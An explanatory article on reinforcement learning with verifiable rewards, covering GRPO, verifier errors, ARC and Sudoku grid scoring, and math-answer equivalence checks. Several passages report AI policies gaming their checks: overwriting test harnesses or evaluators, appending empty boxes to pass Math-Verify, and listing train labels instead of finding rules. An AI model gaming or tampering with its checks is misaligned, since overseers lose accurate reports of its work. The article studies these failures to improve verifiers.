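# What counts as a correct output in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

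## How a verdict on an answer becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a task, a program checks whether the attempt is correct, and training makes attempts like the correct ones more likely. Developers use RLVR mostly to improve reasoning, and they apply it after pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns from a large body of text. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes RLVR as a standard component of training pipelines, with uses in mathematics, logic, coding and agent tasks.

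In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from judgments of which answers people like better, often through a reward model, which is trained on human or AI preferences to give an output a numerical score. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) contrasts preference tuning, which relies on a learned judge, with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which relies on a program such as a unit test or an exact-match check.

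The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" dates from 2024 and the Tülu 3 project, an open recipe for training language models after pretraining, but the idea is older. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that updating a model on whether its answer is correct is "almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning". He says the new part was largely doing this with a language model without damaging its general abilities.

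RLVR spread after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). One of the models in that paper, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went from pretraining to reinforcement learning without first being trained to imitate worked solutions. Its average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of the errors that automatic checks make, reports that most open reasoning models are now built on RLVR.

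### From prompt to reward

Suppose the task is to find the probability of getting at least one head when tossing two fair coins. The model being trained, called the policy, receives the question along with formatting instructions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, was instructed to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another, and mathematical answers had to appear in a specified form, such as in a box. The policy writes a few lines of reasoning and ends with 0.75 in a box. This complete attempt is called a rollout.

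In the extraction step, a program now copies the contents of the box and discards the reasoning. The remaining string, "0.75", goes to the verifier, which is whatever returns the verdict on an output. It can be a program, a proof kernel (the small trusted core of a proof checker) or another model. The verifier checks the string against a reference, the trusted item for this task, which here is an answer key that reads "3/4". The reward is 1 if the verifier converts fractions to decimals and 0 if it compares characters.

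The training algorithm receives only a number, the reward. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward gave equal weight to accuracy and correct use of the required tags.

Verifiers fall into three broad groups. Comparison verifiers extract the answer, standardize its notation and test whether it matches the reference. Execution verifiers run the output, for example by putting a program through a test suite or a formal proof through a checker such as Lean. The third group uses a language model to judge the output, sometimes with a reference answer and sometimes with only a list of criteria.

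### From reward to update

A reward of 1 means little by itself, because the policy may earn it on most attempts at an easy task but only rarely on a hard one, where training should exploit the success. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek-R1 made popular, therefore has the policy attempt each task several times and compares the attempts. Each step of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a less resource-intensive replacement for an older algorithm, which needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. DeepSeekMath's own rewards came from a learned reward model, so GRPO and verifiable rewards were developed separately, though they work well together.

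The comparison yields an advantage for each rollout:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If the verifier accepts two rollouts in a group of eight, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each accepted rollout therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each rejected one has −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The advantages sum to zero across the group.

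The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout if the rollout's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, in proportion to the advantage's size. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the reasoning gets +1.73 along with the boxed answer, even though the verifier checked only the answer. GRPO also limits the update by clipping large changes in probability and penalizing drift from an earlier copy of the model.

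If the verifier gives all eight rollouts the same reward, whether they are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. The formula then gives zero divided by zero. Standard implementations set every advantage to zero in this case, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, so the task contributes nothing to the policy update.

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, with rewards of 1 and 0, the GRPO update for one task is the contrast between the accepted and rejected rollouts multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This multiplier is largest, at 0.5, when the group splits evenly. It is 0.433 when two of eight rollouts are accepted, and zero when all are accepted or all are rejected. The proof covers the first step after sampling and leaves out the two restraints on the update.

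Unanimous groups are common. If the policy solves a task with probability p, eight independent attempts agree with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is less than 1% for a task the policy solves half the time and about 66% for one it solves one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for the model Llama-3.1-8B, and found that 44% of the problems would give no signal with groups of eight, and 17% with groups of 64. *EP-GRPO* (2026) analyzes the logs of an actual GRPO run on mathematics problems, where the share was higher. In that run, 58.77% of 16,882 training steps produced groups of eight with identical rewards, and the share grew as training went on. To avoid such groups, *DAPO* (2025) samples extra tasks and discards the unanimous ones until the batch is full.

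A verifier therefore provides a training signal only when its verdicts differ between attempts at the same task, so a single wrong verdict can matter. If a problem is too hard for the policy and all eight rollouts are wrong, a correct verifier produces no signal. If the verifier mistakenly accepts one of them, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. The +2.65 is well above the +1.73 that each correct rollout got in the earlier example, where two were correct. If the verifier wrongly rejects one of those two, that rollout's advantage falls to −0.38, and the update makes a correct solution less likely.

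### The reward the designer wanted

Gupta and Joshi distinguish the intended reward, which a perfect verifier would give according to what the designer wants, from the reward the actual verifier emits. Training uses the emitted reward, which can be higher or lower than the intended one.

A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier rewards. For example, a quiz program that searches the reply for the word "Paris" will accept "The capital of France is Lyon, not Paris." A false negative is a correct output that the verifier rejects, such as an answer of "180 minutes" that a marking program counts as wrong because the answer key has "3 hours".

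*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the source of the duration example, tested three widely used rule-based verifiers for mathematics. When these accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers on average. A single accuracy figure would have hidden this imbalance, so it is useful to count false positives and false negatives separately.

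A specification error is a fault in the reference or the criteria, and it remains even if the verifier applies them perfectly. If an answer key gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, a marker who follows it exactly will fail a pupil who writes Canberra and give full marks to one who writes Sydney. Measured against the intended reward, the first verdict is a false negative and the second is a false positive. A separate term for these errors is useful because better matching code cannot correct the key.

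The designer may not have settled what to reward. A model that simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. The verdict "correct" is sound if the reward is meant to concern only the final answer, but it is a false positive if the reward is meant to concern valid reasoning. In that case, GRPO will reinforce the striking-out of sixes along with everything else in the rollout. Most RLVR work targets final-answer correctness, which Gupta and Joshi point out is already a choice.

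### Where errors enter

Gupta and Joshi identify four points in the loop where a wrong reward can arise. One is the reference, which contains any mistakes made by the people or other models that wrote it. The survey reports that the reference solutions are wrong for 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a widely used programming benchmark.

The program also has to extract the answer from the policy's output. The policy may forget the box, fill two boxes or put the units inside, and the program must handle each case. According to the survey, the choice of extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by up to 10 points. A designer cannot tell from a low reward alone whether the policy reasoned badly or formatted its answer badly.

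The verifier itself can also be wrong. Its comparison rule may be too strict, or its test suite may cover too little. A language model used as a verifier can be surprisingly lenient. The survey describes models that approved a response consisting only of a colon.

A policy that works as an agent, running commands and editing files, may be able to change the tests that decide its reward. The check can then run as written, but its verdict no longer shows whether the output is correct. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes two experiments in which policies learned to overwrite the test harness or the evaluator.

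The harm an error does depends heavily on whether the policy can learn to cause it. A false positive is exploitable if the policy can produce it often enough for training to reinforce it. A misprint in one answer key out of ten thousand is hardly exploitable, but a verifier that accepts any output containing a certain phrase can be exploited once the policy happens to produce that phrase.

### The case for a programmatic check

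Much of RLVR's appeal is that it avoids using a learned reward model. Such a model only estimates what people would approve of, and a policy trained against it for long tends to find outputs that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek-R1 gives this problem and the resources needed to retrain reward models as the main reasons for using no neural reward models on reasoning tasks. The developers did use reward models for general helpfulness and safety, but they limited the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning because they had found that more steps with those rewards could lead to reward hacking.

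Such experience led to a common view that a programmatic check removes reward-model error and therefore reward hacking. Lambert writes in the course slides *Lecture 5* that mathematics and code "give unambiguous rewards" and so avoid the reward hacking that comes with human feedback. Gupta and Joshi cite a survey in which Srivastava and Aggarwal go further. They argue that RLVR effectively eliminates reward hacking because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) is more cautious and calls verifiable rewards "more resilient".

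The guarded version is easier to defend. A fixed program doesn't rely on a learned estimate of human preferences, which removes one large source of error. But a compiler checks only that code compiles, and a proof checker checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given. How closely such a check matches the intended reward depends on the reference and the criteria, which vary widely between kinds of task. The match should be closest where the whole output is a small grid of symbols and the reference lists every cell.

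## Grid puzzles: matching one answer or obeying the rules

The best-known tasks whose whole output is a grid come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to remove the top and bottom objects. The solver then gets a new input grid and must produce the matching output. Grids have up to 30 by 30 cells, each in one of ten colors.

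### Every cell or nothing

Language models usually receive the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each color, and answer in the same notation. An extraction program finds the answer grid in the output and splits it into rows of digits. The verifier checks that the height and width match the reference, then compares the two grids cell by cell. *MADIL* (Ferré, 2025) describes the standard as strict equality on every test input of a task, with no partial success.

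Exact match is a harsh standard for large grids. A 30 by 30 grid has 900 cells, and a model that got each cell right 99% of the time, independently, would get the whole grid right about once in 8,500 attempts. At 99.9% per cell, it would succeed 41% of the time. Real errors come in clusters, so these figures are only illustrative. But a reward of 1 is rarely a lucky guess, since even a 3 by 3 grid has a billion possible colorings. The rule also determines every cell of the output, so one wrong cell shows that the solver either missed the rule or made a mistake applying it, and exact match gives a 0 in both cases.

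A puzzle's few examples can fit more than one rule, so the organizers allow several attempts. Ferré reports that the original limit was three and that ARC Prize, the current competition, lowered it to two. A task counts as solved if either attempt is right, a measure called pass@2. If a model solves a task 60% of the time, two independent attempts raise its chance to 84%, so scores with different limits are not comparable. A single attempt can also involve a lot of computation. Asadulaev, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator*, follow the two-attempt rule but choose answers by majority vote over 1,000 recolored, rotated, flipped or shifted versions of each puzzle. The rule matters for evaluation, whereas in training each rollout normally submits one grid and earns its own reward.

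The extraction step can lower a model's score considerably. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier ARC-style tasks that each focus on one concept, such as inside and outside. They first counted a grid as correct only if it matched the reference and was in the requested format. They then rescored the outputs, also accepting matching grids in other formats, such as those with brackets around the rows or slashes between them. Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 60.2% to 72.5%, so the stricter check had rejected about one in six of its correct grids. The change also moved it ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 66.0% under both checks. Most other scores barely changed.

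Training should reduce this problem, because a policy soon learns whatever format earns the reward. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), a library of generated puzzles, rewards format separately, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training did, but gives it less weight than a correct answer (0.2 against 1.0).

### Puzzles with several right answers

ARC scoring assumes that each input has one right output, but many puzzles have several. In a 4 by 4 Sudoku, every row, column and 2 by 2 box must contain each of the digits 1 to 4. The puzzle below has four blank cells and two valid completions.

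```
Puzzle        Completion A    Completion B
_ 2 _ 4       1 2 3 4         3 2 1 4
_ 4 _ 2       3 4 1 2         1 4 3 2
2 1 4 3       2 1 4 3         2 1 4 3
4 3 2 1       4 3 2 1         4 3 2 1
```

If a puzzle has two valid completions, A and B, and the stored reference is A, a verifier that compares cells will reject B. This false negative comes from a specification error, because the reference lists one solution as if it were the only one. A policy that finds both completions equally often would learn to produce A and avoid B, even though both are correct.

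A rule-checking verifier for 4 by 4 Sudoku needs no stored solution. It checks that each row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 4 exactly once, and that the output keeps the digits the puzzle supplied. A designer could easily forget the second check. Without it, the verifier would accept the same memorized grid for every puzzle, a false positive that a policy could exploit.

Published Sudoku puzzles normally have a single solution, so matching the answer and checking the rules give the same result. A designer who generates puzzles can run a solver to look for a second solution and discard any puzzle that has one. Other puzzles have many solutions. In the eight queens puzzle, which Asadulaev and colleagues use as a test, the task is to add queens to a chessboard until it has eight and none attacks another. An empty board has 92 solutions, and a board that starts with only one or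 two queens often has several. A maze may also have more than one route to the exit. For these tasks, the verifier should check that no queen attacks another or that the path is unbroken.

Rule checking requires someone to write a program for each type of puzzle, and if the program leaves out a rule, it may wrongly accept an answer that breaks that rule. The designer also has to know the rules and write them down, whereas an ordinary ARC task comes only with examples and an answer.

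### Partial credit

When a puzzle is too hard for the policy, exact match gives every rollout a 0 and so provides no training signal. Partial credit might help by giving a higher reward to the better of two wrong grids. The simplest version is cell accuracy, the share of cells that match the reference.

Suppose an ARC rule changes five cells of a 10 by 10 grid. A policy that copies the input gets 95 of the 100 cells right, so its reward is 0.95 under cell accuracy and 0 under exact match. The high reward does no harm by itself under GRPO, but copying can score higher than a serious attempt. A rollout that recolors the right five cells but gets ten others wrong scores 0.90. In a group with one copy and seven such attempts, the copy gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, the same as if the copy were the only correct answer. Exact match would give all eight rollouts a reward of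 0 and therefore no training signal, which is better than reinforcing the copy.

When a puzzle has several solutions, cell accuracy can score an invalid grid higher than a valid one. With completion A as the reference, completion B is valid but matches 12 of 16 cells and scores 0.75. Changing the top left digit of completion A to 3 gives a grid that scores 0.94, although its first row, first column and first box each contain two 3s. Partial credit for Sudoku works better if it counts the rows, columns and boxes that follow the rules. Completion B then scores 12 out of 12, and the altered grid scores 9.

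Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SSL*, try a coarser kind of partial credit for Sudoku, mazes and ARC. They divide the grid into nine blocks, three across and three down, and count the cells in each block that match the reference. A block with 7 to 9 matches scores 1, one with 4 to 6 scores 2/3, and one with 0 to 3 scores 1/3. The average over the blocks, multiplied by 0.2, is added to the usual reward of 1 or 0:

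reward = exact match + 0.2 × average block score

A correct grid therefore earns 1.2 and a wrong one at most 0.2. Because the scores are tiered, two wrong grids that differ by a cell or two often get the same score, which keeps the policy from fitting noise.

Wu and colleagues trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters using each kind of reward. The table gives accuracy in percent. ARC-AGI-1 is the current name of the original ARC, and ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version from 2025.

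| Model and reward | Sudoku | Maze | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, exact match | 15.5 | 55.8 | 28.3 | 14.9 |
| 3B, cell accuracy | 17.3 | 62.3 | 30.9 | 17.9 |
| 3B, block-wise | 31.0 | 72.5 | 33.3 | 20.3 |
| 7B, exact match | 44.7 | 85.7 | 52.8 | 39.0 |
| 7B, cell accuracy | 45.0 | 85.9 | 53.7 | 38.4 |
| 7B, block-wise | 45.4 | 86.6 | 58.2 | 40.3 |

Block-wise credit came first in every column and doubled the smaller model's Sudoku score. The larger model's gains were mostly small, which makes sense if partial credit helps mainly when exact successes are rare. Even cell accuracy beat exact match in seven of the eight comparisons, so the copying problem did not ruin training here. The comparison between rewards is probably more informative than the scores themselves, because 40.3% looks surprisingly high for a 7-billion-parameter model. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation,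 2026) reports that the 2025 ARC Prize winner scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a 4-billion-parameter model.

Block-wise credit still has both weaknesses of cell accuracy. If a rule changes five cells of a 9 by 9 grid, copying the input earns at least 0.19 of the available 0.2. The bonus's small weight keeps partial credit from outweighing a correct grid, but when a group contains no correct grid, GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies the remaining differences in reward. Wu and colleagues prove that their bonus gives a clearer learning signal if higher partial scores go together with changes that also make full success more likely. That condition could fail for copying. Their method also compares each block's digits with a single reference, even in Sudoku, so completion B would lose credit.

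In a related supervised experiment, Asadulaev and colleagues trained small networks to produce a series of grids, each less corrupted than the one before and the last fully correct. This doubled their smallest network's score on ARC-AGI-1, from 12% to 24%, but on Sudoku it brought no gain and slowed learning. Whether it helps to train on grids that get steadily closer to the answer seems to depend on the puzzle.

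### Right grids from unintended rules

ARC is meant to test whether a solver can find an abstract rule, but the verifier checks only the output grid. Beger and colleagues therefore asked models to state their rule along with the grid, and classified each rule by hand as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong. In one task, the intended rule is to output the color in the middle of the input. Claude Sonnet 4 instead listed the rarest color codes in numerical order and took the second smallest. This gave the right grid, even though the codes are arbitrary labels.

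OpenAI's o3 gave an unintended or wrong rule for about 27% of its correct grids, compared with about 7% for people. The human figure may be too low, because Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. If the designer wants to train a model to find the intended rule, about a quarter of o3's correct grids would be false positives that exact match could not detect.

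A model can also find the intended rule and still fail exact match. When Beger and colleagues showed the puzzles as images, o3 stated the intended rule in 40.0% of tasks but produced the right grid in only 29.2%. It often misread the size of the grid or the position of an object.

A stricter test is to have the model use the rule in several ways. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) adds five tests to each ARC task. The model must write a program that carries out the rule, tell valid pairs of grids from invalid ones, invent a new valid pair, repair a corrupted pair, and find an input that would produce a given output. Some of these tests have many right answers, so the verifier cannot compare the model's answer with a stored grid. Instead, it runs its own program for the task's rule on the input the model proposes and checks for the expected output. This brings rule checking to ARC,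 but requires writing and testing a program for every task.

The five models in the study, all from before the summer of 2026, produced the right output grid on 63% to 89% of the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. They passed all five further tests, which gives the full-task score, on only 21% to 58%. The two scores also ranked the models differently. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest output-grid score, 63.4%, but its full-task score of 38.6% was nearly twice that of MiniMax M2.5, which had an output-grid score of 72.9%. On 50 new tasks, output-grid scores ranged from 17% to 64% and full-task scores from 1% to 8%.

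Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that passes each of five independent tests 80% of the time passes all five only 33% of the time. The models also mostly ran at low reasoning effort. When a model's program was correct but another of its answers was wrong, the program agreed with that answer only 21% of the time on the ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Most of these mistakes therefore contradicted a rule that the model had already written down correctly.

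### Listing labels instead of finding rules

These tests of finished models don't show whether training with the verifier caused the models' shortcuts. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* using logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and labels every train as eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car."

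The same rule can be written in many ways, so comparing answers with a single reference would reject some correct ones. The usual verifier instead applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks that every label is correct. This avoids those false negatives, but a model can pass by just listing the labels (train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on). GPT-5 Mini did this openly. GPT-5 sometimes wrote a list that looked like a rule, in which a train is eastbound if it has any one of several specific cars, with one car listed for each train.

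Helff and colleagues detect such lists by checking every answer a second time after renaming all the trains and cars. Colors, lengths and other properties stay the same. A rule about red cars still works, but a list that mentions train 0 fails because no train has that name anymore. An answer that passes the first check but fails the second counts as a shortcut.

The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles, 250 in each of four difficulty tiers. On the hardest tier, GPT-5 Nano took the shortcut in 184 puzzles (74%) and found a real rule in about 3%, while GPT-5 took the shortcut only once and found real rules for half. A developer who relied on the usual verifier would have wrongly picked GPT-5 Nano, because the verifier would have passed it on about 77% of these puzzles and GPT-5 on about 50%.

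Models took more shortcuts on harder puzzles and when they reasoned more. GPT-5 Mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. None of the models without RLVR took any. This comparison is imperfect because Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and because GPT-5 Nano took 368 of the roughly 500 shortcuts. Two of the three models from the open Olmo family took none despite RLVR training. The third, Olmo 3.1 32B, took 13. It had the same setup as one of the other two but was trained with RLVR for longer.

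Helff and colleagues got stronger evidence by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps each. One copy got its reward from the usual verifier and the other from the verifier that renames trains and cars. Throughout training, they scored both copies out of 10 under both verifiers. For the copy trained with the usual verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. Then its score under the usual verifier kept rising while its score under the renaming verifier leveled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points. For the copy trained with the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

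In this setting, the usual verifier was enough to produce the shortcut, and a better check prevented it. The experiment covers only one kind of puzzle and one fairly small model. The renaming check also catches only shortcuts that use names. A model could still describe every car of each eastbound train and join the descriptions with "or." That list would pass the renaming check, though a test on new trains should expose it.

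### Levels and actions in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of ARC, has no output grid to compare. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes it as the first major change of format since 2019. It consists of turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid, without instructions or a stated goal. The player presses a key or clicks on a cell, sees what changes, and has to work out how the game works and how to win. Each game has several levels, and *Schema* (2026) counts 183 across the 25 public games.

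The game engine decides whether the player has completed a level, and any sequence of actions that reaches the winning state counts. This is rule checking again, as with Sudoku. The score also depends on efficiency. For each level, the ARC Prize Foundation takes a baseline *h* from people playing the game for the first time, using roughly the median number of actions among those who finished the level. If the agent takes *a* actions, its score in the version given by Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, is:

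level score = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

An agent that matches the baseline scores 1, one that needs twice as many actions scores 0.25, and one that needs ten times as many scores 0.01. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions. The foundation's formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow scores up to 1.32, but its text gives a maximum of 1.15, which matches Banwait's version.

Later levels count more toward the game score. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 15. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on levels 1 and 3, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on level 2, and fails level 4. Its game score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1)/15, or 30%. A cap also limits the game score to the weighted share of completed levels, here 6/15 or 40%, so that using very few actions on easy levels cannot make up for failing hard ones.

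Unlike cell accuracy, this form of partial credit is given only for levels the agent has completed, so an agent can't earn it by doing the equivalent of copying the input. As a training reward, it would also distinguish between rollouts that all complete a level, where a reward of 1 or 0 gives no signal. A bug in a game could still produce a false positive. The foundation gives the example of an agent that finds a 2-action exploit in a level that takes people 20 actions. The cap reduces the agent's score from 100 times the human level to 1.15 times, but the exploit still counts as a full success.

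The score also does not distinguish an agent that discovered the rules from one that already knew the moves. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a program that replays human play and scores 100% on every public game. The foundation keeps public-game results off its official leaderboard and tests models on games it has not released.

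## Mathematical answers: deciding when two expressions are equal

A correct mathematical answer can take many forms, such as 0.5, 2/4 and 50% for one half. The verifier therefore has to determine whether two different strings mean the same thing. Most RLVR projects do this with a rule-based verifier, a program with hand-written rules. A popular one is Math-Verify, an open-source library from Hugging Face.

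### Extract, normalize, compare

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, write extraction and comparison as two nested functions:

verdict = equivalent(extract(question, output), reference)

Extracting the answer is hard because a long solution is full of numbers, including intermediate results and guesses that the policy later drops. Prompts make it easier by asking for the answer in `\boxed{}`, a command in the typesetting language LaTeX, and the program reads the last box. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned to get past Math-Verify by appending `\boxed{}` to their outputs.

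Normalization removes differences that don't affect meaning, such as spaces, a final period and the dollar signs that mark mathematics in LaTeX. It also merges commands whose output differs only in appearance, such as `\frac` and `\dfrac`, which print the same fraction in two sizes. Careless normalization can change an answer. For example, deleting every comma turns 10,000 into 10000, which is correct, but it also turns 3,14 (how many Europeans write 3.14) into 314.

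The comparison often runs from cheap tests to expensive ones. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, describes a cascade with three steps:

1. Compare the two answers as text, and accept if they are identical.
2. If they differ, compare them as numbers, and accept if they agree within a small tolerance.
3. If that fails too, pass both to SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and accept if it finds them equal, for example because their difference simplifies to zero.

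Suppose the reference is 600/7, which is about 85.714. The answer "600/7" passes the text comparison. With a tolerance of 0.01%, the answer "85.71" passes the numerical comparison because it is off by about 0.005%, but "85.7" fails because it is off by about 0.017%. The symbolic step is for formulas that are equal but written differently, such as (1 − p²)/3 and (−p² + 1)/3.

No program can do the symbolic step perfectly. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can decide equality for all expressions built from familiar functions such as sine, the exponential and absolute value. Cases that a program could decide may still take too long, so verifiers set a time limit. Xin allowed five seconds per comparison.

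### Off by one above 10,000

The cascade's numerical step uses a relative tolerance of 0.0001:

|answer − reference| / |reference| ≤ 0.0001

A relative tolerance of 0.0001 works for rounded decimals but not for whole numbers. An answer of 1,001 fails against a reference of 1,000 because its relative error is 0.001, but 10,001 passes against 10,000 because its relative error is exactly 0.0001. If the reference is one million, every whole number within 100 of it passes.

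Xin ran the cascade on 1,287 answers that were off by one. It rejected all 1,081 whose reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose reference was 10,000 or more. The overall false positive rate of 16% doesn't show this threshold. A policy could hardly exploit the error at will, since its answer must already be very close to the right one. But off-by-one mistakes are common in counting problems, and the update would reinforce them when the counts are large. Requiring exact equality whenever the reference is a whole number would fix this.

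### Conventions that mathematics doesn't settle

Some choices depend on what the designer wants. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected correct answers that a rule-based verifier had rejected, and sorted them into seven classes. Their examples include the following pairs.

| Difference | Reference | Policy's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Rounding | 1.27% | 1.3% |
| Order | (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5) | (9,3), (6,3), (54,5), (9,5) |
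| Notation for a range | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |

Xu and colleagues count all of these as correct, but whether some of them are correct depends on the question. Whether 1.3% is good enough depends on the precision asked for. Leaving out the degree sign is harmless if the question says "in degrees", but a verifier that ignored all units would accept 5 cm for 5 m. Solutions can be listed in any order, but the order within each pair matters because (6,3) and (3,6) are different points.

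A verifier should usually accept 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3, because the two are equal. But if the task is to reduce 12/36 to lowest terms, a verifier that compares values will accept 12/36 unchanged. Similarly, a symbolic check accepts x² − 5x + 6 as the answer to "Factor x² − 5x + 6." A policy could exploit this on every such task by copying the expression from the question. Plain text comparison would reject the copy, so a more powerful equivalence test can make the reward match the intended one less closely.

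### An audit with rewritten answers

Xin's September 2026 audit measured how much a verifier's design affects its verdicts. Xin rewrote reference answers in ways that preserve their meaning by construction, such as adding a space or turning 1/3 into 12/36. A verifier that rejects such a rewrite has produced a false negative, and nobody has to judge the case by hand. Xin also made rewrites that changed the meaning, such as off-by-one answers, to find false positives.

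The audit used 4,990 reference answers. Most came from published collections of problems, but Xin created 2,000 of them because sets and intervals were too rare in the published ones. Testing 43 kinds of rewrite with four verifiers produced 307,420 verdicts. The verifiers were Math-Verify in its default configuration, which reads LaTeX; Math-Verify configured to read only plain expressions; the three-step cascade; and a program from the DeepSeekMath project that cleans up strings before comparing them.

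The table shows, in percent, how each verifier handled the meaning-preserving rewrites. Coverage is the share of rewrites on which the verifier returned any verdict, rather than crashing or timing out.

| Verifier | Accepted, of all rewrites | Coverage | Accepted, of those with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| String cleaner | 95.2 | 100.0 | 95.2 |
| Three-step cascade | 87.3 | 87.3 | 100.0 |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9 | 100.0 | 79.9 |
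| Math-Verify, plain | 53.8 | 100.0 | 53.8 |

The coverage column shows that the cascade never rejected a correct rewrite and failed only by crashing, which it did on every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction. If a crash gets a reward of 0, it affects the policy in the same way as a rejection, but the developer needs to distinguish the two to know whether to repair the parser or the comparison rule. Counting crashes as rejections would also make a verifier look better on wrong answers than it is, since one that crashed on every input would have no false positives.

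Acceptance ranges from 53.8% to 95.2%, but the two figures cover slightly different sets of rewrites because Xin scored each verifier only on the kinds it is supposed to handle. The string cleaner's score therefore leaves out sets and unreduced fractions, all of which it rejected. On all 31,266 rewrites, Xin's numbers work out to about 87% for the string cleaner and 42% for plain Math-Verify. The range is still wide, but the string cleaner no longer scores higher than the cascade.

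Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the wrong rejections by the default Math-Verify and 74.1% of those by the plain version. Both versions accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected it with a period at the end. Earlier explanations had blamed the difficulty of parsing LaTeX, but stray periods are much easier to handle. The 93.0% depends on the mix of tests, though, because half of the rewrites changed only whitespace or punctuation. The default Math-Verify rejected these about as often (37.2%) as it rejected rewritten sets (37.5%).

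Xin reports matters of convention separately and doesn't count them as errors. The default Math-Verify accepted 75.1% of boxed answers, and the plain version accepted 8.0%. The string cleaner accepted none, because it is designed to run after another program has removed the box. The default accepted every answer in scientific notation, and the other two accepted none. The two versions of Math-Verify gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the meaning-preserving rewrites. A published benchmark score is therefore hard to interpret unless it comes with the verifier's configuration, which it rarely does.

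### How often rules reject real answers

Xin's percentages can't predict error rates in training, because real policies produce some of these rewrites more often than others. Huang and colleagues tested verifiers on actual model outputs. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four training datasets, collected two answers to each question and had GPT-4o label all 8,000 answers. Its labels agreed closely with two human annotators' labels. The table shows each verifier's recall, the percentage of correct answers it accepted, on outputs from a strong 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The last column comes from a fifth dataset, which covers science and other subjects.

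| Verifier | Math | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92 | 86 | 89 | 78 | 35 |
| Qwen-Math | 95 | 94 | 94 | 86 | 58 |
| Math-Verify | 95 | 94 | 95 | 88 | 47 |

Precision, the percentage of accepted answers that were correct, was 98% or higher throughout. Huang and colleagues give an average wrong-rejection rate of 14% for rule-based verifiers, but that figure fits only VERL, the simplest of the three, which mostly matches strings. The other two parse LaTeX and rejected about 7% or 8% of correct answers on the four mathematical datasets. All three did worst on the harder and more varied datasets. They also rejected a larger share of correct answers from strong models than from weak ones, because strong models solve problems whose answers are complicated to write down. This is a problem for training, which is supposed to make the policy stronger.

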